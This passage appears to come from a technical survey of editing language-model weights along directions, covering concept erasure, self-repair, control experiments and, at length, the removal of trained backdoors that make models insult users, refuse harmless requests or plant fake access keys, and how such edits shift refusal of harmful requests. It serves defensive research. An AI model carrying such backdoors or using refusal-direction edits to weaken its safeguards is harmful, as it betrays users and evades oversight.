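Several methods remove something from a model by editing only some of its components, and researchers sometimes use the results to infer where it was located. An early example is ProFS, which Uppaal and colleagues designed to reduce toxicity by editing only MLP output matrices. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for non-toxic sentences from those for paired toxic ones, projected out the average non-toxic activation, and took the leading singular vectors (the main directions of variation) of the remaining differences. In GPT-2, the top two vectors matched insults and swear words in the vocabulary, while the next two matched disclaimers and world politics, so removing all four would also have removed ordinary topics.

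Uppaal and colleagues edited only the MLP layers because earlier work had found that these layers store concepts. If the edit reduces toxicity, that is evidence that the MLP layers contribute to it, but not evidence that the attention heads don't contribute too.

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) choose individual neurons instead. Their method, PISCES, aims to make a model forget a concept such as Harry Potter or baseball. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, so they apply an SAE trained on MLP outputs to the value vectors. They look for SAE features whose top or bottom vocabulary tokens match the concept, check these by hand, and select the value vectors in which such a feature is strong. They then set the feature to a negative value in each selected vector and rebuild the vector from its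 features. Using a negative value goes further than weight orthogonalisation, much as a strength α above 1 does. They leave the other vectors alone because every reconstruction adds a small error.

They tested eleven concepts and compared PISCES with several methods, including RMU, which fine-tunes the model, and MEMIT, which edits MLP weights fact by fact. Every figure below is a percentage of the unedited model's score.

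| Model | Method | Questions about the concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Concept questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
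| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

The last column is the most informative about where the knowledge is stored. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out passages that answered the test questions. If the model could then answer those questions, much of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. Models edited with PISCES resisted relearning best, but they still recovered to 51.5% and 65.4%. The remaining knowledge could be in value vectors that the method did not select, or in attention heads, which it never edits. Resistance to relearning doesn't prove that an edit was precise. MEMIT resisted almost as well in Gemma, but it also destroyed most of the model's knowledge of similar subjects.

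PISCES depends on finding good features. In Gemma, the better the features matched a concept, the less knowledge of it the edited model retained (correlation −0.72). A poor result may therefore mean that the SAE had no feature for the concept, even though the MLP layers stored it.

Steer2Edit, the method by Sun and colleagues, edits both heads and neurons. It starts from a separate difference in means v for the attention output and the MLP output of each layer, and adds a simple matrix to each component's writing matrix W:

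W′ = W + λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, with v̂ = v/‖v‖ and k̂ = Wᵀv̂/‖Wᵀv̂‖

The entries of Wᵀv̂ are the component's write scores, so setting λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ would give exactly weight orthogonalisation. Sun and colleagues instead set λ using g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. If |g| is below a threshold, λ is zero. Above the threshold, λ has the same sign as g and grows with |g|. The edit strengthens components that write along v and weakens or reverses those that write against it.

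For a single neuron, the average input is one number, its mean activation, which affects only the sign of g. So a neuron that is almost never active gets the same coefficient as an often active one with the same value vector.

At equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit raised truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best steering baseline and shortened reasoning by 12.2% more. The truthfulness edits went mainly to a few attention heads, while the reasoning edits were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the two behaviours in different kinds of component. But they calculate the edit coefficients λ from the alignment scores g before running any edited model, so a map of the coefficients mostly reproduces those scores. Their parameter search, which is better evidence, dropped neuron edits for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and head edits for reasoning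 length in Qwen3-4B because they had too little effect. In the other two models they tested on these tasks, the search kept edits of both kinds.

### Self-repair

The rest of the model can also respond to an edit, which makes single-component experiments hard to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on another prompt, then compared the layer's direct effect (what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer) with its total effect (how far that score falls after the replacement).

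For most prompts and layers, the total effect of breaking a layer was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because breaking a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, making the total effect at least as large. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score at middle layers.

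Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this also happens when they ablate single attention heads, in several model families and on general text. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and later components sometimes overcorrected. Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. They roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend freezing the normalisation scale during an ablation, or avoiding ablation to zero. Removing only r from a head's output should usually change the length of the stream less than removing the whole output.

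They also traced part of the repair to a few neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes. Suppose a head writes 2.0 along r, and a later neuron reads this and writes −1.4, so together they add 0.6. Editing the head also stops the neuron from writing its −1.4, so the total falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. The 1.4 difference looks like repair, but the neuron was already subtracting that amount before the edit. Editing only the head therefore correctly measures its net effect, but not the amount it writes.

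Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the erasing neuron is typical. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement (λ = 1) to their value on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

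contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, and it was negative for 52 of them, meaning that those 52 oppose the signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would have made the line bend.

This is good evidence against a switch in that task. It doesn't yet cover self-repair in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words for true and false, and they claim the law only for λ between −1 and 1. Weight orthogonalisation can easily fall outside that range. If a component writes 9 along r on French text and 4 on English text, the midpoint is 6.5, the English value is λ = −1, and setting the contribution to zero corresponds to λ = −2.6. On French text, a strength of α = 0.28 would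 put the component at the midpoint, and α = 0.56 at the English value. Testing these strengths as well as α = 1 shows whether the response changes outside the normal range.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat backups as dormant components and offer a way to find them. They used GPT-2 small and sentences such as the one about Mary and John, where the model must name the person who receives the drink. Three heads normally supply the name, and earlier research had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

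Their method measures the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that matter more in any damaged model. Ahmad and colleagues, who interpret the same circuit differently, found that seven of the ten heads in it that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line law, and that all seven opposed the signal in the intact model.

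In the first example, the comparison by Gong and colleagues would correctly flag head B, because editing B changes nothing in the intact model but stops the French once head A has lost r. But B wrote 1.5 all along and never compensated for A. To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, a researcher can edit A while holding the later components at their original outputs. The French survives if B is redundant, because B still writes its usual 1.5, but stops if the model relies on self-repair, because B can't increase its output. Gong and colleagues ran this test on the heads they had found, and the preference for the right name dropped sharply.

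Editing one component at a time therefore can't answer the self-repair objection. Editing all but one answers most of it, because only the unedited component can still write r to the stream, though later layers might restore the behaviour through a different direction. A cumulative edit answers it only if the list includes the backups, which depends on the ranking. A component that contributes almost nothing on ordinary French text ranks near the bottom by contribution, though its write score may be high. Measuring the contributions again after each edit combines the advantages of both rankings.

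### Editing as evidence of location

Self-repair can hide a component's importance. A successful edit can also make an unimportant component look like the place where the model performs a function. Peter Hase and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for edits that change stored facts. They found that the location a standard tracing method gave for a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. In 2025, Wang and Veitch showed that optimised edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model.

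Such results are unsurprising, because later layers respond to the total along r regardless of which components contributed to it. Changing the weights of a head unrelated to French so that it writes −5r at every token could stop the model from writing French.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same kind of edit works in the wrong place. Success multiplies the odds that the function is at a site by

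P(success | right site) / P(success | wrong site)

If an optimised edit works at 95% of right sites and 90% of wrong ones, a success raises the odds that a site is right by a factor of only 1.06. For an edit that works at 60% of right sites and 5% of wrong ones, the factor is 12, even though that edit fails more often.

Weight orthogonalisation is closer to the second case. At α = 1, it can only delete what a component already writes along r. A component that writes nothing along r on French text will behave the same on that text after the edit, so editing it can't stop the model from producing French. Larger strengths can also reverse and amplify what a component writes. At α = 6, a negligible 0.2 becomes −1.0. The negative feature values in PISCES and the coefficients in Steer2Edit similarly don't limit the change to what the component originally wrote. The success of these edits is good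 evidence that later layers respond to the direction, but weaker evidence about which components normally write it.

Even at α = 1, the edit finds where the model writes r, which may not be where it detects French. In the earlier example of accented letters, editing the layer 10 neuron would stop the French even though the layer 3 neuron does the detecting. The edit can also work for an unrelated reason, such as when r contains part of another feature that the model needs to write fluent text.

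Single edits at α = 1 answer the objection reasonably well if the researcher also edits components with low write scores and the behaviour survives. It also helps to remove an unrelated direction from components that write a similar amount along it, so that the size of the change can't explain the difference. Editing all but one component is less open to the objection, because the component under test keeps its original weights. If the model still writes French, the remaining r must come from unaltered weights. The model should then stop writing French when a random component is left unedited instead.

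Editing components cumulatively reveals little by itself about where a direction is written, because every order ends in the same full edit. The useful evidence comes from comparing the ranked order with a random one. If the model stops producing French after 10 edits from the top of the ranking, but takes 300 edits in random order, the top-ranked components matter. If it takes about 300 edits either way, the ranking is no better than chance, even though the full edit succeeds.

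## Controls and side effects, with a backdoor as the worked case

If a model stops continuing French text in French after a researcher removes r from its weights, the cause may be the loss of the French feature, more general damage from the edit, or some other difference between the two test runs. Control experiments test these explanations by repeating the test with one condition changed.

### What each control rules out

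| Control | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Makes the same edit with a random unit vector | Crediting r with an effect that removing any direction would have |
| Matched random direction | Makes a random change as large as the real one | Mistaking the effect of a large change for the effect of a particular direction |
| Shuffled labels | Recomputes the direction after swapping labels at random | Crediting the concept with an effect of the texts or the procedure |
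| Failed direction | Removes a direction that failed its checks on held-out texts | Trusting an intervention that changes the behaviour even without a good direction |
| Identical code | Runs both models with the same software and precision | Mistaking a software difference for an effect of the edit |

A plain random direction is an easy control to beat, because removing it usually changes an activation very little. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a component of only about 1.6 along such a direction. If its component along r is 20, removing r takes away over ten times as much. Removing a random direction can still change the output, though. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing one at all 80 layers changed the wording of 86 out of 100 answers, while the behaviour under study occurred 42 times instead of 44.

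To match the size of the change, a researcher can pick a random unit vector u perpendicular to r and use

W′ = W − u rᵀW

Each column then moves exactly as far as in the real edit, but along u, and keeps its component along r. For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u = (0, 0, 1), the column (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 2, 0.8). *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses the same idea on activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies it to SAE features, adding random features to the ablated set until their combined contribution is about as long as the real set's.

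Changes of equal size can still disrupt a model unequally, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each control until it shifted the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. They steered Qwen3-14B along a direction meant to stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes. None of 320 random directions matched the real direction's effect, but on average they had 26.5% of it. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than every random control and still be only a rough match for the feature.

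Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control, but the shuffled direction may still contain the feature. If most pairs of texts differ mainly along the French direction, flipping the sign of some differences shortens their average but leaves it close to that line, and rescaling it to unit length undoes the shortening. In Luo and colleagues' main test, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. For weight orthogonalisation the share is about twice as large, because r and −r give the same edit, so cosines below −0.5 count too. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines, which can be computed without running the model again.

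Across 109 steering settings, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while random, shuffled and disruption-matched directions all averaged close to zero. But averages can hide the effects of individual directions, because shuffled directions that point towards the feature and those that point away from it have opposite steering effects, which cancel.

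### A depth probe tested against its own direction

A large gap between the effects of the real direction and its controls means little if the outcome depends on r by construction. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) studied a vision transformer trained only to classify images. At each layer, a linear probe learned to predict the distance to the surface in each image patch. Removing the probe's own direction from the activations raised its error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Sanghavi reports that removing any of ten random directions changed the error by less than 1%, although the average change was 9% at the first layer tested.

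The probe predicts w · x + b. Removing a fraction α of the activation's component along w changes this to

(1 − α) w · x + b

At α = 1, the prediction is b for every patch in every image. The same would happen with any linear probe, including one trained on meaningless labels. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.04 with w, so removing it usually has little effect on the prediction. The test would therefore have given much the same result whether or not the network uses depth.

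Sanghavi also varied α from 0 to 1 and argued that the smooth rise in error counts against circularity, but the formula guarantees a smooth change. The differences between layers are hard to interpret for the same reason. The error rose by only 49% at layer 6. Sanghavi takes this as a sign that several directions carry depth there, but b may instead have been closer to the typical depth at that layer.

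Another experiment swapped the depth component between pairs of images and measured the effect with later layers' probes. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, and a swap at layer 1 kept 12%. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. However, each layer's probe reads a different direction, so the effect could shrink even if the residual stream carried the swapped component unchanged.

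Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation shows only that the direction matters to the probe. Testing whether the model uses depth to classify images would require measuring its classifications. A dose-response curve is also more informative when the outcome is the model's own behaviour. If the probability of French words falls steadily as α rises from 0 to 1, and stays flat for matched random directions, a mathematical identity built into the measurement cannot explain the result.

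### Capitulation under pressure

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested a direction against model behaviour. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models trivia questions, then disputed the answers in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. They counted a flip when a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. They computed the direction as the average difference in activations between flipped and held answers to the same question.

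The capitulation direction had to meet two criteria set before data collection. It had to separate flips from held answers with an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit, and to score at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. The positive control was a direction that had to exist, one that distinguishes conversations with pushback from those without. It scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the capitulation direction's failures were not due to a pipeline that couldn't find directions.

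Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate. Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the direction throughout the residual stream in three models, which is equivalent to a full weight edit.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Change in flip rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | fail | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | pass | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
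| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | pass | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resampled whole questions 2,000 times. Resampling individual conversations would have treated conversations about the same question as independent. With four conversations per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the true variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so the interval would have been too narrow by a factor of √2.5 ≈ 1.6.

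In Qwen-7B the flip rate fell by 4.8 points, from 17.8% to 13.0%, so about three quarters of the behaviour remained. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B as a negative control and conclude that the effect of ablation isn't generic. However, the control's interval extends to −5.9, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen-7B, and the control comes from a different model. Removing matched random directions from Qwen-7B would have been a more direct test. The Llama interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points, which supports their view that a direction can pass a statistical test without affecting behaviour. But three models are too few to show that a higher AUROC predicts a larger effect.

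They also measured the effects of five routine choices that could have changed their conclusions. The choice of software is the most relevant to weight edits. To ablate activations, they used an implementation that can intercept them while the model runs. With it, Llama-8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% when their standard software ran the same weights. If the ablated and normal runs had used different software, they could have mistaken the loops for an effect of the ablation. They used the same software for both, and the loops were equally common in each. Weight orthogonalisation makes this control easy, since any software that runs the original model can also run the edited one.

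Numerical precision mattered almost as much. Running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the labels of more than 10% of conversations, so researchers should store and run the edited and original models at the same precision.

Two of the hazards concern what counts as giving in. In Qwen-1.5B, emotional pushback caused fewer flips than simple disagreement (an odds ratio of 0.41), but counting withdrawn answers together with flips appeared to reverse the comparison (1.47). Many of those withdrawals were not real. When a message mentioned friends who disagreed without asking the model to reconsider, models often replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

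The remaining hazard is reusing a cut-off from one search in another. A cut-off of two standard deviations above the shuffled average worked for comparing about 30 layers but failed for hundreds of attention heads, because some heads' shuffled scores varied widely. The best head in Qwen-7B scored 0.840, which fell short of its own cut-off of 0.924, even though the highest score across all heads exceeded 0.821 in only 5% of shuffles.

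The ablation also changed some of the models' initial answers, before any pushback, so Aamir and Bin Adil compared results only on questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. Weight edits need the same precaution because they are active from the first token.

### Measuring what else changed

An edit can pass all these controls and still damage other abilities. Researchers usually look for such damage in benchmark scores, next-token probabilities on ordinary text and behaviours the edit wasn't meant to change.

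Steering strengths chosen to preserve accuracy on some benchmarks can still harm performance on others. Raj selected strengths that kept accuracy within three percentage points on three tests of knowledge and common sense. The same strengths lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

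The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no questions or answer key. At each position in a text, it compares the original model's probability p(v) for every possible next token v with the edited model's probability p′(v):

KL = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / p′(v))

The KL divergence between the original and edited models is zero only if their predictions agree exactly. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037 nats. Researchers average it over many positions, so the average can be low despite severe damage in rare situations. For example, a model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only after a secret phrase can have almost no divergence from a clean model on ordinary text.

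Tests of other behaviours can catch such damage if the researcher chooses them well, and one good choice is the opposite of the target behaviour. For example, a model edited against capitulation might keep its correct answers only because it ignores all objections. The unedited Qwen-7B corrected 19.4% of its initially wrong answers after pushback, and a sharp fall in that figure after the edit would reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two models with two scoring methods each. Steering improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong but lowered it in three of them when the user was right, which suggests that the models had become more inclined to disagree in general.

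Removing one direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it, so cosines can suggest other behaviours to test. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector's cosine with a model's refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on safety in five of six models. Overlap is less informative in general. Raj measured how steering each of seven behaviours affected the other six, and the rank correlation between cosine and effect was only 0.29, or 0.04 ignoring signs. The cosine gave some indication of whether another behaviour would rise or fall but almost none of how much, so the behaviours still have to be tested.

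### Finding a backdoor's direction

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and that a trigger sets off. Backdoors make good test cases for weight orthogonalisation because the researcher can add the trigger to any prompt to get closely matched pairs.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, applied the plain edit to 33 image classifiers whose triggers were patterns or distortions in the image. Average attack success, the share of triggered images classified as the attacker wanted, fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack, which blends a faint picture over the whole image, resisted the edit on one dataset. Stopping the attack also did not always restore the correct classification. The edited models classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, partly because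 the trigger distorts the image.

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published NEEDLE, a method that adapts the edit to language models. They trained six backdoors into each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a fake access key into program code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by an odd word and the other by a sentence stating the year.

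To find a direction, they had the backdoored model answer 100 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, took the difference in means b, and projected the ordinary mean out of it. Plain removal of the insult backdoor reduced Gemma's attack success to 5.5% with b computed this way, but left it at 100% when they computed b from the last prompt token instead.

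The drawback of this choice is that removing the insult direction might make the model less able to write "stupid" in any context. When Kim and colleagues translated the directions into vocabulary, this one gave words such as "stupid" and "idiots", along with "Bad", a piece of the trigger word. It therefore seems to represent the response at least as much as the detection of the trigger. Divergence on ordinary prompts would barely show such a loss, but asking the edited model to quote an insult from a novel would test for it.

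### Removing one direction while protecting others

Simply removing b also made the insult-backdoored Gemma more likely to answer harmful requests. Kim and colleagues traced this to overlap between b and directions involved in refusing them. They estimated a four-dimensional refusal subspace at each layer by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, then looked for an edit that removes b but leaves everything the matrix writes in that subspace unchanged.

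If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the protected subspace, the edit has to satisfy bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW. The smallest change that does both is

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², with u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the part of b outside the protected subspace. Subtracting along u cannot affect that subspace, and dividing by ‖u‖² makes the subtraction large enough to cancel the whole component along b.

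Suppose a researcher wants to remove the French direction b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) while protecting a formality direction (1, 0, 0). The part of b perpendicular to the formality direction is u = (0, 0.8, 0), and ‖u‖² = 0.64. The column (1, 2, 3) has a component of 2.2 along b. The plain edit subtracts 2.2b and gives (−0.32, 0.24, 3), which changes the formality component from 1 to −0.32. The protected edit subtracts 2.2 × (0, 0.8, 0) / 0.64 = (0, 2.75, 0) and gives (1, −0.75, 3), which has no component along b and keeps the formality component at 1.

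The protected edit moved the column by 2.75, compared with 2.2 for the plain one. If b has a cosine of s with the protected subspace, the change grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). This factor is 1.09 for s = 0.4 and 2.3 for s = 0.9. If b lies entirely within the subspace, no protected edit exists.

Protecting each matrix doesn't fully protect the residual stream, because editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which may then write different amounts in the refusal subspace. Kim and colleagues therefore edit the layers in order, from 12 to 34. After each edit, they run the model on stored prompts and answers and compare its four coordinates in the refusal subspace with those of the unedited model. They fit a regression that predicts the four missing amounts from the layer's neuron activations, and add the result to the MLP output matrix. The regression penalises large coefficients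 because there are more neurons than observations, so many solutions would fit equally well.

The correction must not bring the backdoor back, so it writes along directions adjusted to have no component along b. In the French example, the model would restore one unit of formality by writing (1, −0.75, 0), which adds 1 to formality and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to French.

Each layer has its own b, so the edit doesn't keep any single direction out of the whole stream. Gemma's output normalisation can also bring back a small component along b. Kim and colleagues account for this normalisation in the correction step, but they apply the removal formula to the raw matrix.

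### What the edit removed and what it cost

NEEDLE reduced average attack success across the six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with ordinary answers, uses the same knowledge but left attack success at about 29% in both models. It also changed the models more on clean prompts, with an average divergence of 0.50 nats in Gemma and 0.55 in Qwen, compared with 0.03 and 0.11 for NEEDLE. Average benchmark performance fell by less than 1% after NEEDLE. The edit also reduced attack success from 100% to 0.5% in a larger, 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

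The share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully rose by an average of 3.95 percentage points in Gemma and fell by an average of 3.74 in Qwen. The Qwen average fell because of one backdoored model, where the share dropped by 28.5 points. In the other five, it rose by 1.2 points on average. All these changes are relative to the backdoored models. Backdoor training had already altered how those models respond to harmful requests, so the changes don't show how close the edited models are to the originals.

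Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method on one of Gemma's insult backdoors.

| Edit | Attack success | Rise in harmful responses (points) | Benchmark loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of b, layers 12–34 | 5.5% | 14.01 | 0.26% | 0.04 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.62 | 0.67% | 0.04 |
| Four protected, no correction | 2.0% | 6.70 | −0.31% | 0.04 |
| Full method, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 5.83 | 0.21% | 0.05 |
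| Full method, layers 1–22 | 0.0% | 2.48 | 3.45% | 0.21 |
| Full method, all 34 layers | 0.0% | 2.08 | 4.05% | 0.22 |

The plain edit and the full method have almost identical benchmark scores and divergence, so the plain edit would have seemed harmless on those measures alone. Only a direct test of the overlapping behaviour, using 749 requests, showed that the plain edit added about 105 harmful answers.

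Most of the improvement comes from protecting four directions instead of one. Across the edited layers, the insult direction in Gemma had an average cosine of 0.11 with the main refusal direction and 0.40 with the four-dimensional subspace. The main refusal direction therefore accounts for about 1% of the insult direction's squared length and the subspace for about 16%, so checking only the first cosine would have missed nearly all of the overlap. For comparison, a random direction in a model of this size would have a cosine of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. The layer-by-layer correction is less well supported, because the difference between 6.70 and 5.83 points is only six or seven answers in a single model.

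Even the full method added 5.83 points, so the four directions may not cover everything the model uses to refuse. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a similar limit in steering, where removing the refusal direction from a steering vector did not fully restore safety.

Editing all 34 layers eliminated the backdoor and added only 2.08 points of harmful responses, but it increased the benchmark loss from 0.21% to 4.05% and more than quadrupled the divergence. This edit differs from the edit of layers 12 to 34 only in layers 1 to 11, so editing those layers must account for the extra damage. The trigger probably doesn't yet shift the early activations consistently, so b would be mostly noise there and removing it would delete unrelated information. Editing layers 1 to 22 also eliminated the backdoor, even though the last 12 layers could still write along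 their own b. Every range that worked includes layers 12 to 22, and editing them alone would show whether they are enough.

### When the backdoor is itself a refusal

The backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests were the hardest to remove. After the edit, their attack success was still 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen, and at most 6.5% in Gemma. The unwanted behaviour is nearly the same as the one the method tries to preserve, which is refusal. Only the triggered answers are refusals, so the difference in means between triggered and ordinary answers mostly represents refusal.

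Kim and colleagues changed how they found the direction for these backdoors. They ran the model twice on each prompt followed by its ordinary answer, once with the trigger in the prompt and once without it. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the difference between them reflects the trigger's influence rather than the text of a refusal. This separates the two behaviours better, but the signal is much weaker than for the insult backdoors.

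Fine-tuning on triggered prompts reduced the attack success of these backdoors to 0.5% in all four cases, but it raised harmful responses by 11 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. If two behaviours share most of their directions, a researcher has to accept either some of the unwanted behaviour or some damage to the wanted one.

### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

NEEDLE works only if someone has identified the trigger and knows how the attacker inserts it, because every direction comes from comparing triggered and untriggered prompts. Karayalçin and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for a defence and use their edit only to study how backdoors work. Kim and colleagues present theirs as a second step, to be used after a method that detects triggers. If that method recovers only part of the trigger, b may be wrong.

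*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) looks for the directions in the weights instead, by comparing the weight changes from backdoored fine-tuning with those from benign fine-tuning. Most of the backdoored model's main directions of change lie within 30° of the benign ones, but a few are more than 70° away and carry the backdoor. The comparison itself needs no triggered inputs. As controls, the study also removes random directions and the directions most closely aligned with benign fine-tuning.

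Kim and colleagues leave open whether a removed backdoor would return after more fine-tuning, as much of the lost knowledge did in models edited with PISCES. Adding a second trigger for the same insult would also help test what the direction represents. If the direction mainly represents the insult, removing it should disable both triggers, even if the researcher knew of only one.

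## Removing a direction and adding it back by steering

If removing a backdoor's direction from the weights makes the attack fail, the model needed that direction to respond to the trigger. Removal doesn't show whether the direction could cause the response by itself, so a researcher has to test that by adding it to the activations on clean inputs. Karayalçin and colleagues edited the weights and also ran this second test on the unedited image classifiers, counting how many clean images the models then assigned to the attacker's class.

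### Necessity, sufficiency and the four outcomes

Researchers have to test removal on inputs that normally produce the behaviour, to see whether the behaviour needs the direction, and addition on inputs that don't, to see whether the direction is enough to produce it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) follows this rule, removing SAE features from inputs that contain a relation and injecting them into neutral ones. In the French example, a researcher would remove r and run the model on French texts, then add r to the unedited model and run it on English texts.

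Researchers usually describe removing a direction as a test of necessity and adding it back as a test of sufficiency, but both words mean less here than in logic. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls features necessary if suppressing them makes a model reason worse, and warns that this does not imply logical necessity. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests necessity only on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context. Adding a direction may also bypass the computation that normally creates the feature. For example, steering could make a model write French after English text without involving any component that recognises French.

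| Removing r stops the French? | Adding r produces French? | Likely reading | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model writes r on French text, and later layers respond to it | Removal and addition work for different reasons |
| Yes | No | The behaviour needs r and something else as well | The added amount was too small, or zero is an abnormal value |
| No | Yes | Later layers respond to r, but the model has another way to produce French | The test texts produced no French to begin with |
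| No | No | The model doesn't use r for this behaviour | No edit at that place could have changed the output |

The alternative in the last row is a reason to run a positive control. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) steers along and ablates a direction that encodes a rotation imposed on a moving agent, to test whether the model controlling the agent uses that direction to decide how to turn. It also steers at the same token along a direction for the target's bearing. If steering along the bearing direction changes the turn and intervening on the rotation direction doesn't, the failure is evidence about the rotation direction. The paper makes all these edits to activations.

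Even when removing a direction has a clear effect, the activations may still contain the information that direction carried. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trained models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, ablated the direction that a probe had found in one layer's activations, and then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case. For example, if a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), a probe may use only the first copy. Ablating that copy breaks the model if later layers use it and has no effect if they use the other, but the activations still contain y in both cases.

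Jiang then used INLP to remove what linear probes could still detect. Relative accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, compared with under 3% when he removed random subspaces of the same size. In one of these models, ablating the single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Therefore, if removing r stops a model from continuing French text, the model depends on what its components write along r, but it may still represent elsewhere that the text is French.

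### When adding works and removing does not

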